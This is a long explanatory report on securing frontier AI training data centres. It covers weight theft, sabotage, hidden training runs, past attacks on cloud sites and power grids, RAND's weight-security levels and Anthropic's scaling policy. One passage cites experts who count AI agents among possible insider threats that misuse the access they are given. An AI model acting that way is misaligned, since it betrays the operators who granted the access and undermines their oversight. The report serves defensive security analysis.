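# Physical security and state oversight of frontier AI training data centres

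## What does a frontier training data centre contain, and what could go wrong there?

A frontier model is an AI model that was about as capable as the best in existence when its developer made it. Companies train these models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Most of the computation is done by accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The long computation that produces a model is called a training run. Its output is a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

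People who work on the security of these sites worry about three dangers: a thief could copy the model's weights, a saboteur could ruin a training run or the site itself, and a company or government could secretly train a powerful model. Governments can set security rules, help defend sites against other governments, and demand to see what goes on inside.

Frontier training data centres are very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was an Amazon site at New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts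 on average. These figures are rough, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### One training run, from data to users

Commercial developers publish little about their training runs. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) is a better guide because it documents in unusual detail how six open models were made. The models' weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them, and the largest model trails the best commercial systems, but the steps are the same as in any large run.

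*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides the computing side of a site into four zones, for access, storage, computing and management. These zones help show where each of the steps takes place.

Data enter through the access zone, which connects the site to outside networks and checks who is logging in. Dedicated machines there transfer the data to the storage zone. The K2 Team has published 21.6 terabytes of its training data. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main phase of training.

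The computing zone holds the accelerators. The K2 Team used servers with eight GPUs each, joined by a fast network. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that in each training step, every GPU processes a slice of the training data and shares the result with all the others, and then they all update the model at the same time. If one GPU finishes late, the rest sit idle. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 of these steps in its main phase, with about 34 million tokens in each. The team split the model's weights across the machines, so each GPU held only a small share.

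Frontier sites do the same on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes networks that join more than 100,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 302,400 accelerators in autumn 2026. With that many parts, failures are frequent. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures every day and sometimes every hour, and OpenAI has seen several network links fail within a minute. Before OpenAI redesigned its network, a single link failure would often crash the whole training job.

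During training, the system stores checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the model's weights, and usually more. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, describes a checkpoint as the complete training state, which includes the optimiser's records (running figures used to calculate the next change to each weight) and the seeds of the random number generators. Somebody who obtained such a checkpoint could therefore continue the training as well as run the model.

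The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 over the main phase. They deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps, and a scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage in case the cluster's own storage failed. Each extra copy limits what a fire or a saboteur can destroy, but it also gives a thief another copy to find.

After the main phase, the team ran a shorter one on selected data and longer documents, then spent about 13 days having the model practise tasks such as search and tool use and training it on demonstrations. The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of 379 billion numbers. They fit on one ordinary disk drive, and also in the memory of one of the team's eight-GPU servers, which has 1,128 gigabytes. A large part of why the weights are worth stealing is that a single machine can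 run a copy of the model, even though training it takes a whole building of them.

A commercial developer next copies the weights to the machines that serve users, possibly making many copies across several sites. A gateway in the access zone receives users' requests, passes them to those machines and logs what goes in and out. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that some developers also still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this practice to fade.

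The management zone holds the software that assigns jobs to machines, the records of users' permissions, and the monitoring systems. Administrators working there can configure machines in the rest of the site, so their accounts are valuable to an attacker.

### What surrounds the computers

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave most of physical security to a separate effort: the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff.

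According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, operators power their sites from the grid, their own plants (often gas turbines), or both, and keep backup generators that typically burn diesel. A rack of 72 GPUs, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

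The control systems that run this physical equipment are called operational technology, or OT. They are computers that operate pumps and switches, and they have their own faults and passwords. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on power or cooling can stop a site's service without touching the machines that hold the model.

Epoch AI points out that a gigawatt-scale site can involve thousands of construction workers from several organisations, and that vetting them all is hard. Technicians, guards and contractors also need access once the site is running. Manufacturers source hardware components from all over the world, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker, including a state, could tamper with parts before they arrive. They describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured.

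### Developers, operators, chip makers and states

One company rarely controls a whole site. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene on Oracle's cloud and Nvidia's chips, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Abilene is part of Stargate, a wider project that also involves the investment company SoftBank. Meta, however, both owns and uses its largest site. Colossus 2 in Memphis is more unusual because two of its users develop rival frontier models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users.

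The developer who cares most about the weights may not employ the guards or own the machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe this as a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator wants protection from code its tenants bring in. Normally, whoever administers a computer can read its memory. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's owner. Guo and Tomlinson recommend building on this partial solution. Trust then shifts towards the chip maker, who has to get the design right.

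A company's home government writes rules and may offer help that no company can buy, such as intelligence about attackers. If the data centre is abroad, the host government has power over the land and the grid. Foreign governments are also the most capable attackers.

### Runs that span several sites

Some training now takes place across more than one site. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire, so that both could work on the same job. The company laid or repurposed dedicated fibre-optic cables to connect them. Microsoft said it built so far from the first site because of the availability of land and power.

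Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 this way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on the model, describes training in step across groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97% on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0's training run, which was smaller and used older chips. The loss from spreading training across data centres therefore seems to have been tolerable.

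Sites can also share the work more loosely, since the different kinds of training work need not all happen in the same building. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists pre-training, reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with scored results) and the production of synthetic data among the kinds of work that training now includes.

It is unclear how common training across multiple sites will become. Epoch AI judged in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they adopted widely scattered training, and its best guess in late 2025 was that single-site training would stay the norm for two more years.

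The main security change is that traffic which used to stay inside one building now crosses open country, and Guo and Tomlinson list its interception among the threats. Oversight also gets harder, though perhaps not by much yet. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains frontier models, but that the shift to reinforcement learning could change this.

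### Theft, sabotage and unmonitored training

It is tempting to treat "security" as one quantity that a site has more or less of. The three dangers show why that fails.

Thiergart gives several reasons to fear the theft of model weights: the developer loses something very expensive, the thief can remove the safety training, and nobody controls any longer who uses the model or for what. A strong defence is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside world. A remote attacker then cannot copy the weights over a network and needs someone or something inside. But an air-gapped system cannot serve a model to the public. An air gap around the training site also does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and copies its abilities without access to the weights.

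Damage to the substation that feeds the site can stop a training run even if the air gap is intact. A second power supply, spare equipment, and a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere help in that case. Thiergart worries about tampering with the training data or the model itself that has only a gradual effect and is very hard to detect. Ordinary hardware faults make such sabotage even harder to identify. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong results without any error message. An operator who finds strange numbers will have to work out whether a chip or a person is to blame.

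Unmonitored training is a different problem, because even a well-guarded site can hide a training run from the public. The building is hard to conceal. Epoch AI can identify the rows of chillers in satellite images, but adds that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the computers inside. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could carry out 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Counting buildings therefore reveals little about what anyone trained in them. Guards and air gaps don't help with this and may well hinder oversight, because inspectors are also outsiders who need access.

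Possible attackers range from amateurs, through criminal groups and insiders (people who misuse their legitimate access), to states that have made a site a priority target. The research organisation RAND based its five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, on a similar ranking. Thiergart counts AI agents among the possible insiders, as do Guo and Tomlinson, because developers give agents real access and let them act on their own.

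A state's goals may also change. Thiergart argues that once rivals have models of similar quality, they gain less from theft and more from sabotage, especially if AI has begun to speed up AI research and a delay of weeks could decide who leads. Much of the argument's strength depends on that last condition, which is a forecast. The weaker claim, that a country with good models of its own still has reasons to attack, is easier to accept.

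The developer or operator may itself be hiding unmonitored training, and it also hires the guards, keeps the logs and decides who gets in.

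## What have past attacks on data centres and other infrastructure shown?

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Iran was retaliating for a US and Israeli attack that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure before. The targets were ordinary cloud sites serving all kinds of customers, but the strikes are the closest precedent for a state attack on a large training site. Most other evidence comes from attacks on power grids and one uranium plant, a few plots, and a series of thefts.

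### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that local fire departments shut off the backup generators as well as the main supply while they worked. Backup generators therefore cannot keep a site running when firefighters need all power switched off. About 60 services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud arm, stopped working properly. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services that failed across the region.

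The outlook for recovery worsened over the following months. Two days after the strikes, AWS said that recovery in the UAE was progressing. On 30 April it expected repairs there to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). The Gulf sites had been hit several times by then, according to Tom's Hardware, and in April a second part of the Bahrain operation failed, taking the whole operation offline.

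On 15 September AWS stopped trying to recover some of its customers' data. Data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, is permanently lost, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) reports that AWS cannot restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

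AWS had planned for the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, explains that the zones stand some distance apart but always within 100 kilometres of each other, so that data can pass between them with little delay. That is far enough to stop one fire or power cut from spreading, but the drones struck two of the three UAE zones. Many customers had relied on one zone to take over from another, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that backups further away were the customers' own responsibility. Unlike most accidents, an attack can target several places, so backup sites only help if the same attack can't reach them all.

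This carries over well to the data at a training site, and the remedy is cheap. A developer who keeps copies of its checkpoints in a distant region can lose a building without losing the model. The machines are harder to replace. AWS's customers could move because other regions had room for them, but nobody is likely to keep a second site the size of Abilene idle in case the first burns down. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, says people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI already is. A developer could therefore still have its half-trained model but lack the computing capacity to finish training it.

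Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't solve this either. A single attack is unlikely to hit both of Microsoft's linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, but those two work together on one job, whereas Amazon's zones are meant to take over from each other if one fails. If accelerators at both Microsoft sites take part in every training step, losing either site will probably stop the run until engineers reconfigure it for the remaining hardware.

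Concern for staff safety also delayed the recovery. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon saying that it first needed a "careful assessment to ensure the safety of our operators". The company did not say whether anyone was hurt. The same applies to a training site, where spare parts in a warehouse are of little use while the building may still be on fire or under attack. The guards, fences and cameras at AWS sites are meant to keep out intruders, as Chan points out, and do nothing against drones.

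### Why Iran chose a data centre

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target and that the aim was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the reason was Amazon's support for the US military. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either enemy was using these buildings. It also suggests that Iran wanted to scare off investment in the Gulf and disrupt everyday life there. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether any US military computing was affected.

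Iran's ignorance matters because outsiders often can't tell who is using the computers in a large AI site either. A data centre that serves both civilians and a military can be a lawful target if, among other conditions, the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker can hardly judge this when cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where their work runs. The problem is worse for frontier developers because armed forces want their models. Kahn cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during its strikes on Iran. An enemy may then treat any building where such a model is trained or run as part of the war effort, regardless of what the building is being used for at the time.

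Stargate UAE, planned for Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI site outside the United States. Cheap energy and plentiful money drew the companies behind it to the Gulf, and the region still has both.

### Gunfire and arson on the power grid

Attackers can stop a data centre without reaching it by cutting off its power. On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers that carried power to Silicon Valley, according to *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026), an assessment by Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer. The attack caused about $15 million in damage, and repairs took 27 days. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power.

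On 3 December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 homes and businesses without electricity, some of them until 7 December. An elderly woman who depended on an electric oxygen machine died, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Kiersten Todt, a former chief of staff at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thinks the industry neglects physical threats to data centres, and she brought up attacks on North Carolina's grid when IT Brew (2025) asked her about those threats.

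In the most recent case, on 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed power cables in south-west Berlin. A far-left group, the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), claimed the attack and complained of the "insatiable" energy demands of AI and other digital technology. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, according to grid operator figures reported by Computer Weekly. Roughly 10,000 households had power again within a day, but most of the others waited until 7 January. DW reports that the army helped to fuel emergency generators. An 83-year-old woman died during the blackout.

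The Californian attack showed the value of a second route for power. This may be harder to arrange for a frontier site, because a utility that can reroute electricity to thousands of scattered customers can't necessarily bring a gigawatt to a single address. A site with its own gas turbines is less exposed to this problem, but it relies on its gas supply.

The Moore County and Berlin attacks showed how many people depend on the same few pieces of equipment. Berlin's hospitals had to run on emergency generators, and people at home with medical equipment had less to fall back on. A power cut is less dangerous for a training run, which can stop and restart from its last checkpoint. The K2 Team saved checkpoints so often that a sudden power cut would have lost well under a thousandth of the work, plus the time needed to restart. A four-day blackout would be expensive for a developer, but nobody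 would die from the interruption to training. However, the same building may also be serving users, some of which may be hospitals. And if Thiergart is right that a few weeks could decide who leads in AI, a pause in training could be enough to serve a rival state's aims.

The worst case is that an attack damages large transformers beyond repair. Manufacturers build many of these to order, and in 2024 an advisory council to the US government reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. The utilities in California and North Carolina recovered much sooner by making repairs and finding available replacements, so these attacks are poor evidence for an outage of several years. However, both attacks happened before AI companies began ordering the same equipment in bulk, and neither destroyed everything at its site. Slow replacement of large equipment is a real danger for a training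 site, but the evidence for it comes more from reported waiting times than from past attacks.

### Cyberattacks that reached machinery

Attackers can also do physical harm through operational technology (OT), the control systems for physical equipment. On 23 December 2015, intruders in the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored supply within about six hours, largely by working the switches by hand. On 17 December 2016, another cyberattack hit a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour.

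These outages were short, but the electricity companies' control centres were still not working fully more than two months after the 2015 attack. Restoring the systems behind a service can take far longer than restoring the service itself, and data centre operators would face the same problem. They could probably shut down the accelerators safely and wait, which an electricity company can't do with its customers. Running by hand would be harder for them than it was for the Ukrainians, who had old manual equipment and knew how to use it, because the racks need a constant flow of coolant. Engineers would also want to be sure of the controls before trusting them with billions of dollars' worth of chips.

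Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in June 2010, broke centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. The plant's control systems were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to the internet, so the program had to be physically carried in.

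Stuxnet showed that an air gap can fail to stop sabotage, though people often cite it as proof that air gaps don't work in general. A saboteur only needs to get something harmful in, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights must also get them out unnoticed, which for the largest K2-Horizon model means moving hundreds of gigabytes. An air gap is therefore a better defence against theft than against sabotage.

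An air gap works only if the network is actually disconnected. According to War on the Rocks, North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from a South Korean military data centre in 2016. South Korea's defence ministry found that somebody had connected the internal network, which was supposed to be separate, to the internet. The stolen files were about a third the size of the K2-Horizon weights. Someone at a training site has to keep checking that the network is still disconnected, particularly after contractors have worked there.

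Stuxnet also caused damage that looked like ordinary breakdowns. The frequent hardware faults at AI sites would give a saboteur the same cover. Unlike the engineers at Natanz, developers who find out that something went wrong, and roughly when, can go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work from there. The K2 Team kept only some of its older checkpoints, so it would have lost more work this way than in a power cut, but it could still have saved most of the run.

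### Plots, threats and attacks on people

In April 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, before he did any damage. HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged* quotes the prosecutor thanking a "concerned citizen" who had reported the man's online posts. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the Internet", and according to The Star's *FBI* (2021) he believed that the site served the FBI and the CIA. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison that October.

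He was surely wrong about the internet. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that Amazon generally sets up its services so that the loss of one data centre matters little. The plot shows that an attacker's beliefs about a site can make it a target even when they are mistaken, much as with Iran five years later. The same applies to training sites, but someone who believed that destroying one building would set back a frontier developer could well be right, because so much of the computing is in one place. The warning about the plot came from a member of the public, not from any security at the site.

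The reinsurer Pool Re lists a 2007 plot in which an al-Qaeda affiliated cell reportedly considered attacking the Telehouse data centre in London. It also lists a February 2025 case in which police charged a man with an act of terrorism after he allegedly threatened to burn down xAI's data centre in Memphis. Pool Re judges that any terrorist attack on a data centre in Britain would most likely come from one person or a small group using simple methods. It puts the chance that terrorists could intend such an attack at 40 to 54%.

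In 2026, attackers targeted the homes of people connected with AI. On 6 April someone fired 13 rounds into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers." PBS reports that nobody was hurt. Four days later a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says he had travelled from Texas to kill the head of an AI company. In Michigan, a township treasurer resigned over death threats about a Stargate data centre site.

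In Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies extremism at the Royal Military College of Canada, describes a "substitution effect". As executives get bodyguards and corporate campuses lock down, violence moves to easier targets, such as local officials whose addresses are public and who have no protection. If he is right, better security at a training site could leave the people around it more exposed. A handful of incidents can't establish that, and most opposition to data centres is peaceful. But an operator that counts only incidents at the site will miss some of the danger to its own staff, who may also be attacked at home.

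### Equipment stolen on the road

Thieves have found that AI hardware is easier to steal before it reaches the data centre. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, reports that industry leaders and investigators who spoke to NBC estimated losses of more than $100 million between June and late October 2026. NBC identified about two dozen thefts across the United States since 2025. One load bound for a site in Georgia lost $13 million worth of equipment, and a single server rack worth $10 million disappeared on its way to Texas.

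Figures from CargoNet, which tracks stolen freight, are consistent with this. Fortune (2026) reports that US cargo thefts of all kinds fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, while their average value rose from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000. TechSpot reports the same pattern for a recent quarter in 2026, when there were 26% fewer thefts than a year earlier but the value more than doubled. Thieves also took goods other than chips, including 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules meant for data centres, stolen in April. Police recover some of the goods, including data centre cooling equipment found in California in May.

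The sums are small compared with the value of what the companies are building. At $10 million a rack, $100 million buys ten racks, while the accelerators at Abilene would fill about 4,200. A developer might lose more from the delay than from the theft if work can't continue without the missing part. New hardware holds no model weights, so stealing it has not brought these thieves closer to stealing a model.

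Loss of custody is the more serious problem, because a state might tamper with parts on their way to a site. If criminals can steal a truckload of equipment, a more patient attacker might be able to intercept one, tamper with it and send it on. There is no public evidence that this has happened to AI equipment, but an operator who recovers a stolen shipment would be wise to treat it as suspect. The thefts also matter to governments that want to track AI chips, since some of the stolen chips will presumably end up in undeclared data centres.

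### Finding out who did it

Iran wanted people to know about its attack, but the facts still came out slowly. Amazon first blamed the outage on connectivity and power problems, then said "objects" had hit its buildings. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, according to The Stack.

Attribution is much slower when the attackers stay silent. Nobody has been charged over the Metcalf attack, and two years after the Moore County shootings the police had made no arrests. The US Justice Department did not charge six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included those on Ukraine's grid until October 2020, almost five years after the first blackout. Journalists have traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

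A claim of responsibility doesn't always settle who carried out an attack. After the Berlin arson, some reports noted that the Vulkangruppe's letter read more clearly when translated back into Russian, suggesting a foreign author. Dawn (2026) quotes a spokeswoman for the German interior ministry who dismissed this and called the letter authentic. The official view is plausible, since the group had claimed a dozen attacks since 2011, but the doubt was useful to anyone who wanted to create confusion about who was responsible.

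For a training site, slow attribution weakens any threat to punish the attacker, whether through the courts or by a government. More urgently, the operator has to decide whether it is safe to restart. Gunfire or a drone strike is plainly an attack, but a developer whose training run keeps going wrong may not know whether anyone has attacked it. It has to choose between restarting on machines that someone may have tampered with and leaving them idle while engineers investigate sabotage that may not have happened.

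## How are protections for model weights graded, and where do companies stand?

Past attackers on infrastructure have ranged from a lone man in Texas to the armed forces of Iran, so whether a developer's weights are safe depends on who is attacking. Companies and researchers usually specify the attacker using a scale that RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale covers only theft, so a site could rank high on it and still be easy to sabotage.

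### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind an operation. Each class has all the abilities of the ones below it. A security level is the protection needed to stop the matching class, and it includes every measure from the lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more skilled hackers who attack at random | A second login step besides the password; logs of access to sensitive data |
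| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people before anyone uses the weights; software that lets staff work with the weights but not copy them; a programme to spot insiders |
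| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; weights that stay encrypted in use; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for the weights; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

The definitions get more cautious at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers at its level. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

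SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary security measures everywhere, including tracking every copy of the weights. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level. SL3 does cover them, and its main change is that far fewer people and programs can access the weights. At SL4, a developer builds the most important limits into hardware instead of trusting ordinary software to enforce them, which makes work much less convenient.

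### How RAND judged what attackers can do

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Four also apply to ordinary office networks: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are: weaknesses specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical entry; suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights if an attacker finds a forgotten copy.

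RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route in a single operation. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and an attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes scored above 1 only for the two strongest classes.

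These scores are informed opinion rather than measured success rates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of their views. The lower half of the scale has much firmer support than the upper half, because the experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

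RAND suspects its scores are too low, because many of the national security experts said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but the secrecy also means outsiders can't check some of the evidence. The scores also describe a single attempt, and a state can try many times.

A newer problem is that the classes depend on skill being scarce. Thiergart pointed out in May 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If AI gives a criminal group abilities that only a state had in 2024, a site built to RAND's SL3 list no longer stops all the attackers it was meant to stop.

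### Where companies stand

Companies don't publish their level, so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, guessed a year and a half ago, in May 2025, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower.

Anthropic's position is easier to follow because the company logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company adopted the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4 that May, as a precaution against risks it expected from coming models. The company had already outlined its planned controls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. Staff would get only temporary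 access to weights, with another employee's approval, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

Despite the similar name, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires less than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company said it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It argued that these people would be more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a fair argument about that one danger.

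A larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division. For a model that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" but doesn't promise to reach that level unilaterally. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats.

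Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. For weight security, whether this holds depends on how similar the developers' models are. If a rival has an equally good model with weaker security, a thief can steal that one instead, and Anthropic's extra spending does little to protect the world. Anthropic's own security matters most when its model is clearly the best. The policy partly recognises this by promising that, when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

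Version 3.1, from April 2026, changed little. It defined more precisely what counts as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

Even the industry-wide recommendation may be too weak by RAND's standards. Anthropic wants the protection to hold against teams backed by "top-tier states", but RAND's SL4 is meant to stop only those states' routine operations. A model that could automate AI research seems likely to attract their top-priority operations.

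Anthropic does not yet claim that its defences can stop states. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarises the company's latest account of them. They are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considers this unacceptable for models as capable as Anthropic's newest ones.

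Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Several of these steps resemble RAND's SL3 measures, but they don't amount to a security-level rating.

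Four other developers published versions of their commitments in 2025, and only Google DeepMind's can be compared directly with RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its own security standard for models it rated "High" in capability. Meta promised to restrict access to a high-risk model and protect it against theft, and xAI aimed to keep its most important model information from motivated non-state attackers.

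### Who checks

RAND says its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that judging whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial. A developer that says it has "reached SL3" is giving its own opinion unless it says who tested it.

SL2 requires external reviews, and SL3 adds a well-funded, elite outside team that plays the attacker with access to the system's design and code. If such a team tried and failed to get the weights, that would be stronger evidence of security than any list of controls.

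According to rud.is, Anthropic's August document names ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There are good reasons not to publish one's own weak points, but readers can't tell how much the caveats matter.

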